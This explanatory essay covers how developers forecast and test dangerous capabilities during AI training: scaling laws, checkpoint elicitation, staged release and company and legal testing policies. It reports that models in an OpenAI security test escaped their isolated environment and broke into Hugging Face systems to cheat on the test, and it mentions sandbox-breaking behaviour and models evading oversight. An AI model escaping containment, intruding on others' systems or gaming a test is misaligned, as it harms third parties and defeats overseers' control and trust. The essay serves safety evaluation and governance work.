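# Predicting dangerous capabilities of an AI model before and during training

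## How a model is made, and when it can be tested

Large AI models acquire their abilities from training data, and their developers cannot know in advance exactly what those abilities will be. A company trying to make a better programming assistant may end up with a model that can also break into other people's computers. Predicting dangerous capabilities means identifying them early, while the developer can still change the training, build protections or decide against release. Developers do this by extrapolating from smaller models, testing unfinished versions, letting their own staff use a model first, and then widening access step by step.

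A model's *general capability* is how well it does across many kinds of task, which developers usually summarise in one score. A *hazardous capability* is a narrower ability that could enable severe harm, such as breaking into protected computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon. Hazardous capabilities are hard to predict, in large part because even a good forecast of the general score is not enough to tell which ones a model will have, or when.

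A model would have a dangerous capability if, starting with one employee's password, it could take control of a company's whole network unaided. It would have to find a flaw in a program on the network, write code that exploits it, collect more passwords and move from machine to machine without setting off alarms. How far the model's training has gone affects what its developer can learn about this capability and do about it.

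### From trial runs to general release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. Before spending that, a developer trains small models and fits a *scaling law* to them, a curve that relates a model's error or score to the computation, data or size used in training. The developer can express the gap between these small models and the planned one as *effective compute*, meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms and data. The planned model does not exist yet, so the developer can test only other models, such as the small trial models or last year's product. If none of them can take over the network, that is weak evidence that the planned model won't be able to, because of *emergence*, the appearance in larger or longer-trained models of an ability that was absent, or not measurable,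 in smaller ones. However, the developer can still change any decision about the planned model. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a developer who is not confident of training a safe model at the planned scale should train a smaller or weaker one instead.

*Pre-training* comes next. In this long first phase of training, the model learns to predict text, and the developer saves copies called *checkpoints*, or snapshots at some companies. Testers can measure how well a checkpoint predicts specialised text, such as security manuals and attack code. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice among large AI companies, describes such measurements as a source of information before ordinary benchmarks become usable. Good prediction of attack code suggests that the model has absorbed the material, but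 doesn't show whether it can use it. The developer can still stop, change the data or the method, or guard the model more closely. Guarding the model matters even if nobody ever releases it, because a high-risk system can do harm if someone steals or leaks it, as the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) points out.

In *post-training*, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning turn the pretrained model into a usable assistant or agent. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Testers can now tell the model to break into a simulated company network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, so a model's success at such a task may depend more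 on this phase than it used to. During this phase, developers must decide whether to continue training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, holds that no frontier reinforcement-learning run should continue without structured safety documentation.

The heaviest testing comes towards the end, when the developer has several candidate versions, one of which will become the product. For hazardous capabilities, the developer often also tests a *helpful-only version*, trained to comply without refusing, to see what the model could do if its safeguards failed. Some developers also run an *uplift trial*, an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. In the network example, the developer might give computing students a practice network and give only half of them the model. At this stage the developer can still add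 safeguards, restrict the model to certain users, or withhold it.

A test result applies to the version tested, and versions differ. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), notes that the outside testing group METR received an early version of one Anthropic model that was stronger at AI research than the version the company released. Some developers are trying to test a nearby checkpoint and then use automatic measurements to confirm that little has changed since. The Frontier Model Forum says these techniques are not yet reliable. Outside assessors are, however, gaining access to unfinished versions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a November 2026 plan under which they can receive checkpoints, source code and training data.

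The next step is *internal deployment*, in which the developer's own staff use an unreleased model for real work. This work provides useful evidence because the tasks are longer and messier than test tasks, and nobody designed them to expose anything in particular. But the model now works near the company's real systems, so if it can take over a network, the developer's own network is the first within reach. OpenAI therefore treats the move from research to internal deployment as a separate boundary, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass first.

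Outsiders get access to a model last. In a *staged release*, the developer gives access in steps, by model size, user group or function, and watches the results before widening it. The same model can be at two steps at once. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how Anthropic offered one model under two names: Fable, open to everyone, with filters that block high-risk security work, and Mythos, with looser filters, for organisations that the company has vetted. When a developer releases a major model, it usually also publishes a *system card*, a report on the model's tests and risks.

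At this stage, the developer can still tighten the filters, limit access or withdraw the model. But if it has published the *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall them. The UK government therefore advises developers to deploy models in small or reversible ways before large or irreversible ones.

### Why a half-trained model is hard to test

The middle of pre-training would be the best time to learn of a dangerous capability, when months of work remain, but it is a bad time to run most tests.

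A checkpoint from that period does little more than continue text. Given the instruction "find a flaw in this server and use it to get in", it may continue with more instructions, as if completing a student's worksheet, or with a forum reply telling the author not to break the law. Taking over a network also requires typing a command, reading the output, noticing that it failed and trying something else, and the checkpoint has had little or no practice at this. So it scores close to zero. It may lack the knowledge, or it may have the knowledge and lack only the post-training that would let it act, in which case the score will jump a few months later without the model having learned much more about security. The score alone does not distinguish these cases, and the Frontier Model Forum cautions that a benchmark may be uninformative on an early-stage model for this reason.

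Testers can try to close the gap by *elicitation*, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, extra attempts or further training. They might put several solved examples before the question, so that a solution becomes the natural continuation, or they might copy the checkpoint and give the copy a short course of post-training. This short course will probably be worse than the real one, so the result is a lower bound on the model's ability. If the copy takes over the practice network, the model has the ability, but a failure doesn't show that the ability is absent.

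Another approach is a *precursor evaluation*, which tests for an easier skill, such as finding the faulty line in a page of code, that is expected to appear before a related hazardous one. A checkpoint can do this without running any commands. The test gives useful warning only if models learn to spot flaws long enough before they learn to exploit them.

### Ability, hazard and tendency

The network example raises three questions that are easy to confuse: how capable the model is in general, whether it can take over the network, and whether it would.

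Two hypothetical models sit the same four exams, in mathematics, science, law and programming. Model A scores 90, 90, 80 and 60, and Model B scores 75, 75, 80 and 90. Both average 80, so they would appear as the same point on a chart of general capability. If taking over the network requires ten steps in a row, and each model's chance of getting a step right is (crudely) its programming score, Model A completes all ten with probability 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, and Model B with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Model B is therefore more than fifty times as likely to succeed, despite having the same average score.

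Elicitation can change these results. If the tester allows one retry at each step and the attempts are independent, model A's chance of success per step rises from 0.6 to 0.84, and its chance of finishing rises from 0.6% to about 17%. Without retries, the tester would have reported model A as harmless. Model B's chance of finishing rises to roughly 90%.

Real models differ in this lopsided way partly because of what developers choose to train. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, written by Carter Musheno for the Washington think tank CSIS in 2026, argues that as models improve, they become more dangerous faster in some fields than in others. Training favours skills that are easy to check, such as coding, and attacks on computers take place entirely online. Someone who wants to make a pathogen still needs materials and a laboratory, however much a model helps.

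To act on a finding, a developer needs to have decided how much capability is too much. A *capability threshold* is a level of hazardous capability, defined in advance by a developer or in a rule, at which stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "High" level, which calls for safeguards before deployment, and a "Critical" level, which calls for them during development too. Developers therefore need to test for the Critical level before the model is finished.

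*Propensity* is what a model tends to do, as distinct from what it can do. Shevlane and colleagues' proposal separates tests for dangerous capabilities from tests for the propensity to use them. Model B might refuse to attack a network, attack any network a user names, or attack one that nobody mentioned because the answer to its assigned task is stored there. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed an incident close to the last case. Models in an internal security test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. CSIS treats the episode as an early case of dangerous capability and unwanted behaviour compounding each other.

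Good behaviour in tests is therefore only partly reassuring, because users find ways around refusals and thieves who have the weights can train the refusals away. As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues suggest treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it misbehaves.

### False alarms, missed warnings and warning time

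A test can be wrong in two ways. In a *false alarm*, the result suggests a dangerous capability that the model does not have in practice. For example, Model A might take over the practice network because its training data contained a published solution, but fail on a network it had never seen. In a *missed warning*, the model has a dangerous capability, or a propensity to behave badly, that the tests fail to reveal, perhaps because the model refused, or because the testers gave it poor tools or never thought of the relevant task. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a missed warning about propensity. Limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed failures that the company's existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access.

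A developer can trade missed dangers for false alarms, or the reverse, by moving the level that triggers action. The UK government describes buffer thresholds, which are set below the level of real concern so that a model is unlikely to pass the dangerous level before protections exist. The Frontier Model Forum notes that companies may prefer to examine too many models, because missing a capability is worse than doing extra testing. That seems right for testing, which is fairly cheap, but less obviously right for the measures that follow an alarm. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the stricter security that OpenAI adopted that summer caused significant costs and delays to its research, and the expanded monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computation it covered. A company that takes such measures several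 times in response to false alarms may start to discount its own alarms.

A correct warning can still come too late. *Warning time* is the interval between the first credible sign of a hazardous capability and the moment when the capability could do harm. Testing uses up some of that time. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with earlier models take days, and that closer study of a model near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings look worrying. If testers receive a candidate version three weeks before launch and need two weeks to test it, one week remains to build filters, monitoring and a vetting scheme for users.

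Public dates give a rough idea of how long it takes to build safeguards. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. Later that month, Help Net Security reported that a significant number of training and testing jobs were still waiting for more secure environments, although the Hugging Face break-in had also prompted that work. At Anthropic, early signs in training had suggested that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable. In the model's system card, Anthropic dates the first internal use to February 24, 2026, and explains that it then gave the model to only a small number of partners because of its hacking ability. Information Age's *Anthropic releases ‘Mythos-level’ chatbot to public* reported that the public got a model of the same class in June, with safeguards that passed security questions to an older model. That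 was more than three months after Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. Companies also time releases for commercial reasons, so these intervals do not measure safeguard work alone. They still suggest that the work takes weeks or months, while a test on a final candidate may finish only days before launch.

The deadline also depends on who could do the harm. Petty criminals can use the network-breaking model only once the public has it, so for them the deadline is general release. A hostile state might steal the weights during training, so for that threat the deadline is earlier. If the model itself might attack systems unprompted, the deadline is before it first gets access to any, which can be months before the planned launch.

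## Company policies and laws that decide when testing happens

Some of these deadlines fall during training, so a developer needs a rule for when to test an unfinished model. Anthropic (2023) set one in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a public commitment to add safeguards as its models became more capable. The policy required the company to test for dangerous capabilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar rules within a year. All three companies have since dropped the fixed compute multiples, and the laws that now cover them mostly let the developer decide when to test.

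### What counts as a fourfold rise

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives the clearest definition of effective compute, a measure that accounts for better algorithms and data as well as raw computation. Effective compute has risen by a factor of K if the pretrained model has improved on the relevant tasks as much as the baseline model would have with K times the training computation.

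Suppose the last model Anthropic tested took 10²⁵ operations to train, and that with the methods of the time each doubling of computation cut prediction error by 5%. A fourfold increase is two doublings, which would reduce the error to 0.95², or about 90% of what it was. The next model takes 2 × 10²⁵ operations, but it has better data and a better training method, and its error is 88% of the old model's. Solving 0.95ⁿ = 0.88 gives about 2.5 doublings, which is a factor of between five and six. Raw computation only doubled, but the better data and training method supplied a further factor of nearly three, so the new model is past the fourfold mark and needs testing.

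When a model reaches the trigger for testing depends on the material used to measure its error. In 2023 Anthropic proposed measuring error on a general set of test text. By 2025 it planned to use a weighted mix of material more closely related to dangerous capabilities, such as coding and science, and described the choice as an open research question. A model that had improved mainly at coding would reach the trigger sooner under the 2025 plan than under the 2023 proposal.

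A rule based on multiples also spaces the tests unevenly in time. If a 100-day run ends at 20 times the effective compute of the last tested model, and effective compute builds up at a roughly steady rate, the fourfold point arrives on day 20 and the sixteenfold point on day 80. Those sixty days are the longest gap between tests, and the three-month timer does not shorten it. Anthropic also warned that performance may not rise in step with computation in the middle of a run. It therefore promised to fine-tune checkpoints somewhat before testing them, and suggested that more dangerous models might need a test at every doubling of effective compute.

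### Why the alarm has to sound early

A model could go from harmless to dangerous between two tests. Anthropic tried to prevent this with a *safety buffer* of the kind the UK government describes. It aimed for a sixfold gap in effective compute between the level that triggers the alarm and the dangerous level, wider than the fourfold interval between tests.

The buffer has to be larger than the interval between tests, with some margin for the time that testing takes. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute and is tested at every fourfold increase. A sixfold buffer puts the alarm at 10 units. In the worst case, the model passes a test at 9.9 units and is next tested at 39.6. That test triggers the alarm while the model is still about a third below the dangerous level, so training can continue for a while as the testers work. A threefold buffer would put the alarm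 at 20 units, and a model that passed at 19.9 would not be tested again until 79.6, well past the dangerous level.

If a test gave a warning and the next set of safeguards was not ready, Anthropic had to pause training and determine whether the test had been too cautious. If the company found that the model had already passed the dangerous level, it would lock down the weights immediately, and its senior staff would consider deleting them.

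This scheme works only if the developer knows the level of effective compute at which a model becomes dangerous. That would take a scaling law for the hazardous capability itself, which Anthropic did not have. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) describes a review from October 2024 which found that the tests in one field had never been designed to establish the sixfold buffer, and that staff had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. The company thought the risk was small because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later. It dropped the sixfold figure that month because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

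### How Anthropic loosened its timetable

The second version of the policy, in force from October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the timer from three months to six. Anthropic had found that the shorter interval led its teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. The same review showed that the company had finished its latest round three days late, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A longer interval seems a reasonable tradeoff for better tests, because even an on-time test gives no warning of an ability it fails to draw out.

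Anthropic replaced the numerical buffer with a requirement to make the case that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold, even allowing for the post-training improvements that others could be expected to make. If it could not, it would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Testing and the decision were supposed to take about a month. Staff also had to forecast informally how much further training and better elicitation would raise the results before the next round of testing. If a model came out just below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could allow a smaller increase than the usual fourfold before that round.

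This approach doesn't require a scaling law for dangerous capabilities, but it gets harder to apply as models improve. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold. It acknowledged, however, that this possibility was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like.

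Version 3 of Anthropic's policy took effect on February 24, 2026, the day that the company's staff began using Claude Mythos Preview. Version 3.4, in force since July, has no computation trigger. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that it judges to pose significantly greater risks of sabotage by a misaligned model, or of the automation of research, than those in earlier reports. It also promises a separate analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, or if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of those same two kinds. After such a finding about an internal model, it has 30 days to publish the analysis.

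Anthropic also dropped its original commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It now says it can't make such commitments alone, because if a careful developer stopped, less careful ones would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, such as when it has a clear lead with a very capable model and does not yet have a strong argument that the risk is contained.

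The main change for early warning is that the trigger is now a judgment by Anthropic, whereas the first two versions used a measured quantity or a date. The 30 days begin when Anthropic determines that an internal model is riskier, and the required reports don't cover a model that is still in training and that nobody has deployed. Anthropic can still test such a model, and the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on its review before internal deployment. But the 30 days can start late if the company is slow to recognize the risk. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch report on the company's stock-market filing, says Anthropic admitted that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration in model development immediately, and that it might fail to notice one in time in the future. The company is considering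 another revision of the policy.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version drops the compute multiple and ties testing mainly to deployment. It covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, any agent that substantially advances the state of the art (even if only staff will use it), and existing models whose conditions of use change a great deal, for instance because outsiders can now fine-tune them. Each of these first goes through automated tests with pass marks fixed in advance. Slower studies, such as work with outside experts, follow if the company's safety advisers want more evidence.

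For models still in development, OpenAI would choose a suitable checkpoint to test if its forecasts and threat analysis suggested that the model might pose a severe risk before release. This is a sensible use of effort, but it makes the early test depend on a prediction. If staff do not foresee that a coding model will be good at breaking into networks, they have no reason under this rule to test for it partway through development. A rule that sets tests at a fixed multiple has the advantage of requiring them even when nobody expects to find anything.

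In August 2026, the same month it determined that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. The 2025 terms therefore record what it had promised up to then.

Google DeepMind began in 2024 with the widest interval of the three, a test for every sixfold rise in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its framework is built on "Critical Capability Levels". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of company policies, quotes version 3.0 of the framework, which defines each level as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. By 2025 the company had replaced the sixfold rule with regular "early warning" tests. Like Anthropic's buffer, each test's alert threshold is set low enough to show that a model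 might reach the critical level before the next round, but DeepMind doesn't put a number on the gap.

| Framework | Trigger during training | Other timing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every 4× in effective compute | Every three months |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Every 4× in effective compute | Every six months of post-training gains |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | None | Risk Report every three to six months; 30 days after finding an internal model significantly riskier |
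| OpenAI, 2023 | Every 2× in effective compute | Before and after training |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A chosen checkpoint, if forecasts suggest severe risk | Before deployment |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Every 6× in effective compute | Every three months of fine-tuning progress |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | No fixed multiple | Regular tests with alert thresholds |

Nine of the twelve companies whose policies METR compared in December 2025 had something in writing about when or how often they would test. The exceptions were Cohere, xAI and NVIDIA.

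### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the case against counting computation

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, under the first version of its policy. The company reported that the model solved 64% of the problems in an internal coding test, compared with 38% for its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus. But effective compute had risen less than fourfold, so the compute trigger alone would not have required new tests. Anthropic assessed the model anyway and lists an overview of the results among its past capability assessments.

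If a model made the same jump as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a test of hacking, it could go from well below an alarm threshold of 50% to well above it within a single testing interval. Sonnet's jump was on an ordinary coding test, which does not measure hacking, and nobody has suggested that the model was dangerous. The jump has at least two possible explanations. Post-training may have taught the model to use what it already knew, which would have little effect on the pretraining error that effective compute tracks. Or many of the problems may have been similarly difficult, so that a modest general improvement let the model solve many of them at once.

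Critics of using computation to trigger testing argue that reinforcement learning, better tools and better prompts can all add abilities out of proportion to the computation they use. Anthropic acknowledged this problem in 2025, when it counted post-training improvements in calendar months because it had no metric for them. OpenAI observed the same year that advances in reasoning were producing new capabilities with less training than before, which also let it release models more often.

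Effective compute doesn't include computation spent when the model is in use. A model that finds a working exploit in 10% of its attempts, and can check whether an exploit works, has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. Its effective compute stays the same because it hasn't been trained any further. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, causes a similar problem, because the small model can gain abilities that would have taken far more computation to develop from scratch.

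Defenders reply that computation was only meant as a first filter. It is easy to measure, and it is one of the few things a developer roughly knows about a model before training starts. Developers can use it to choose which models to examine closely, then rely on that examination to judge whether they are dangerous. Under Anthropic's second policy, for example, a model fourfold ahead of the last one went on to full testing, while a model below that mark and within the six months needed none.

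I think this reply is about half right.

A false alarm from this kind of filter leads to a few weeks of unnecessary testing, but a dangerous model that doesn't set it off isn't examined closely at all, so the filter needs to be combined with other triggers. Anthropic also had a time-based trigger and the discretion of its Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI's 2025 framework covered distilled models that turned out unexpectedly strong.

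### What the law requires

Legislators have mostly used raw computation, which is easier to verify than effective compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models above 10²⁶. The imaginary model from earlier, at 2 × 10²⁵, would fall under the European rule but not the Californian one, no matter how much its better methods added to its effective compute. These thresholds determine which models the laws cover, but not when those models must be tested.

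The most detailed text on when to test is the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories carry out a full risk assessment before they put a model on the market. During development, they run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, based on factors such as time, training computation, stage of development or the computation used to run the model. The Code thus allows but does not require a rule like the one Anthropic had in 2023. Signatories must also define measurable tiers of risk, and a passage that METR quotes requires at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

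SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, but the law sets no interval between tests. The framework must also cover catastrophic risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must send summaries of any assessments of these risks to the state every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they specify.

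The effect of these laws depends on what companies write in their own policies. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's document for complying with the Californian and European rules, covers models OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", internal ones that might circumvent oversight. It commits the company to a set of automated tests before deployment, but not to risk assessment during development, which "may" take place. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic's separate compliance document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment. A law that enforces a company's own promises gives the company a reason to promise less, particularly about the middle of training, when testing is hard to schedule and outsiders can see little of it.

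New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published frameworks and adds a duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary policies served as a foundation for all three laws, which helps explain why the laws resemble those policies.

A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. Thirty days is usually enough time to study one model closely, but it leaves perhaps two weeks to act on the result. Testing at that stage also comes too late to affect how the developer trained the model or who used it inside the company.

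## Extrapolating from smaller training runs

Anthropic's sixfold safety buffer needed a scaling law for each dangerous capability, which the company did not have. Researchers can forecast how well a planned large model will predict text, often to within 1%, by training small models in the same way. Their forecasts of its score on a particular task are less accurate, and are least accurate when the small models cannot do the task at all.

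### The basic curve

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its *loss* is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2.5 corresponds to a typical probability of about 8%, and a loss of 1.75 to about 17%, so lower is better. The basic scaling law relates loss to computation:

L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

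Here C is the amount of training computation and L(C) is the loss of the finished model. E is the part of the loss that remains however long training lasts, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A sets the size of the gap between a small model's loss and E, and α sets how quickly that gap shrinks as computation grows.

To fit the law, a developer trains several small models and finds the values of E, A and α that best match their losses. Plotting L − E against C on logarithmic axes should then give a straight line, because log(L − E) = log A − α·log C. Extending the line to the planned budget gives the forecast.

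Suppose that runs of 10¹⁹, 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations end at losses of 2.500, 2.294 and 2.131. If the floor is 1.5, the losses exceed it by 1.000, 0.794 and 0.631, so each tenfold increase in computation shrinks the gap by about 21%, and α is 0.1. Four more tenfold increases, to 10²⁵ operations, would shrink the gap to 0.251, for a forecast loss of 1.751. But a curve with a floor of 1.6 and a steeper slope also matches the three small runs to within about 0.003, and it gives a forecast of 1.785. The two forecasts differ by 0.034, roughly ten times as much as the curves differ on the three small runs.

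*Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) describes the same problem in general terms. Uncertainty about the exponent matters more the further the forecast is from the small runs, uncertainty about the floor makes the forecast less certain still, and a change in the data or training method can change the curve itself. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the law to several separate samples of runs, using models with 4 to 34 million parameters (the weights that make up a model). The fits agreed near the data and extrapolated well over about one order of magnitude, but they diverged further out because their estimates of the floor varied widely.

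In the same experiments, small models were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not fit a usable law. With 64 they could fit one roughly, and with 256 they could fit it accurately. Larger models were less sensitive. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of random settings came close to the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A developer who tunes the small models badly will therefore mistake the effect of poor settings for the effect of size.

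Careful loss forecasts are very accurate. *InfoLaw* (2026) presents a scaling law that also accounts for data quality and repetition. The law predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters on data mixtures not used to fit it, with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum error of 0.96%.

### What OpenAI forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known forecasts of this kind. Using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, the company fitted a scaling law that included a minimum achievable loss. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, it predicted the model's final loss with high accuracy. The loss was measured on OpenAI's own code, which was not in the training data.

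OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's programming ability, measured by its pass rate on a set of Python problems called HumanEval, from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computation. It found that the average negative logarithm of the pass rate fell roughly as a power of computation, like the gap in the loss law. It sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and those for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

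These groups did not include the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI also restricted the fit to problems that every model had solved at least once in a large number of attempts, because a pass rate very close to zero is difficult or impossible to estimate. OpenAI therefore showed that a developer can forecast improvement at tasks that small models already complete occasionally, but a hazardous capability that models still lack is more like the 15 excluded problems.

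The report also described tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks that larger models do worse on. On one of them, Hindsight Neglect, accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the smaller models would have wrongly predicted a further drop.

### From the right answer's probability to a score

A model can become more likely to give the right answer long before its test score changes. Many researchers therefore first predict the probability that the large model will assign to the right answer, then convert that probability into a predicted score.

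Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, used this method to forecast the scores of two models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They trained 16 small models, with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, for about 1% of the computation that the two large ones took. Their first step used a version of the scaling law that treats model size and data separately:

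L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L is now the *task loss*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer, divided by the answer's length. The second step used an S-shaped curve:

Score(L) = b + a/(1 + e^(−k(L − L₀)))

The score starts near b, the score expected from guessing, and rises by up to a as the loss falls. L₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the rise, and k, a negative number here, sets its steepness.

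On four of the eight main tasks, the forecasts for both models were within two percentage points of the actual scores. The average error across all eight was about four points. When the researchers predicted scores from model size and training data in a single step, the average error was more than 30 points.

The first step went wrong on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The forecast loss was 13% too high for the smaller target model and 16% too high for the larger one, so the predicted scores were too low. For a dangerous ability, predicting too low a score would mean missing a warning. The second step went wrong on Winogrande, a test of commonsense reasoning that the researchers left out of the main eight because its results were noisy. The forecast loss was only 4.5% off, but the score they calculated from the large model's actual loss was still off by 24%.

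*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains one reason why the conversion is unreliable. A multiple-choice score also depends on the probabilities the model gives the wrong answers. If a model raises the right answer from 2% to 4% while a tempting wrong answer goes from 1% to 5%, its loss on the question improves, but its choice changes from right to wrong. On one science test, the log-probability of the right answer tracked computation closely for about 90% of questions. Comparing that answer's probability with those of the other options reduced that share to about 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relation further. A forecaster would need to predict how much probability the model will give each tempting wrong answer, and nobody has a well-tested law for that.

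Forecasts for tasks in which the model writes out a solution are more relevant to dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into a network, than forecasts for multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues tried to forecast how well a 12-billion-parameter model would solve school maths problems in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025). Their forecasts based on training compute became reliable only when the fit included models trained with at least about 1/100 of the target model's compute. OpenAI had succeeded with models trained with 1/1,000 of the target's compute, but on problems chosen because small models could sometimes solve them.

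The 2025 experiments also used a different measure, the probability that a model assigns to a reference solution written in advance. The relation between that probability and the pass rate was steady even in models trained with about 100,000 times less computation than the target. This is promising for early warning because a small model assigns some probability to a correct solution even if it never produces one. But the resulting forecasts were no more accurate overall, and a developer would still have to predict the large model's probability for the reference solution. For a hazardous capability, somebody would also have to write a working attack, and the model might later find a different one.

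A model's average performance across tasks is easier to forecast than its performance on a single task. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (Gadre, Smyrnis et al., 2024) could predict the average error over a set of tasks, but its predictions for single tasks were much noisier. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from that paper and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or was too noisy to show a clear trend.

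The 39% also depends on the experimental setup, and better measurement would probably raise it. For example, results on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell in one set of experiments but followed a clean scaling law in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. The 46 tasks were ordinary language tests, so the figure doesn't show how often a forecast of hacking ability would work. It does show that a smooth average can hide a lot of irregularity, which makes it hard to infer one dangerous skill from general progress.

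### Emergence and the thirty-step task

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" (Wei et al., 2022) drew attention to emergence, where models below a certain size scored no better than chance on some tasks while larger ones did well.

Schaeffer and co-authors replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from how researchers measured performance. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises their objection that a measure such as accuracy may show no improvement until a model passes some level of skill, while a more sensitive measure would show steady improvement. Testing too few times can have the same effect, because a model that rarely succeeds may fail every test.

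For example, if a task has 30 steps that must all be right, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p³⁰.

| Success per step | Average steps right, out of 30 | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 24 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 27 | 4% |
| 0.95 | 28.5 | 21% |
| 0.99 | 29.7 | 74% |

A researcher who counted correct steps would see a model improve gradually from 24 to almost 30, while one who counted completed tasks would see almost none and then a steep rise. If the model had a 0.80 chance of getting each step right, a hundred attempts at the whole task would most likely produce no successes.

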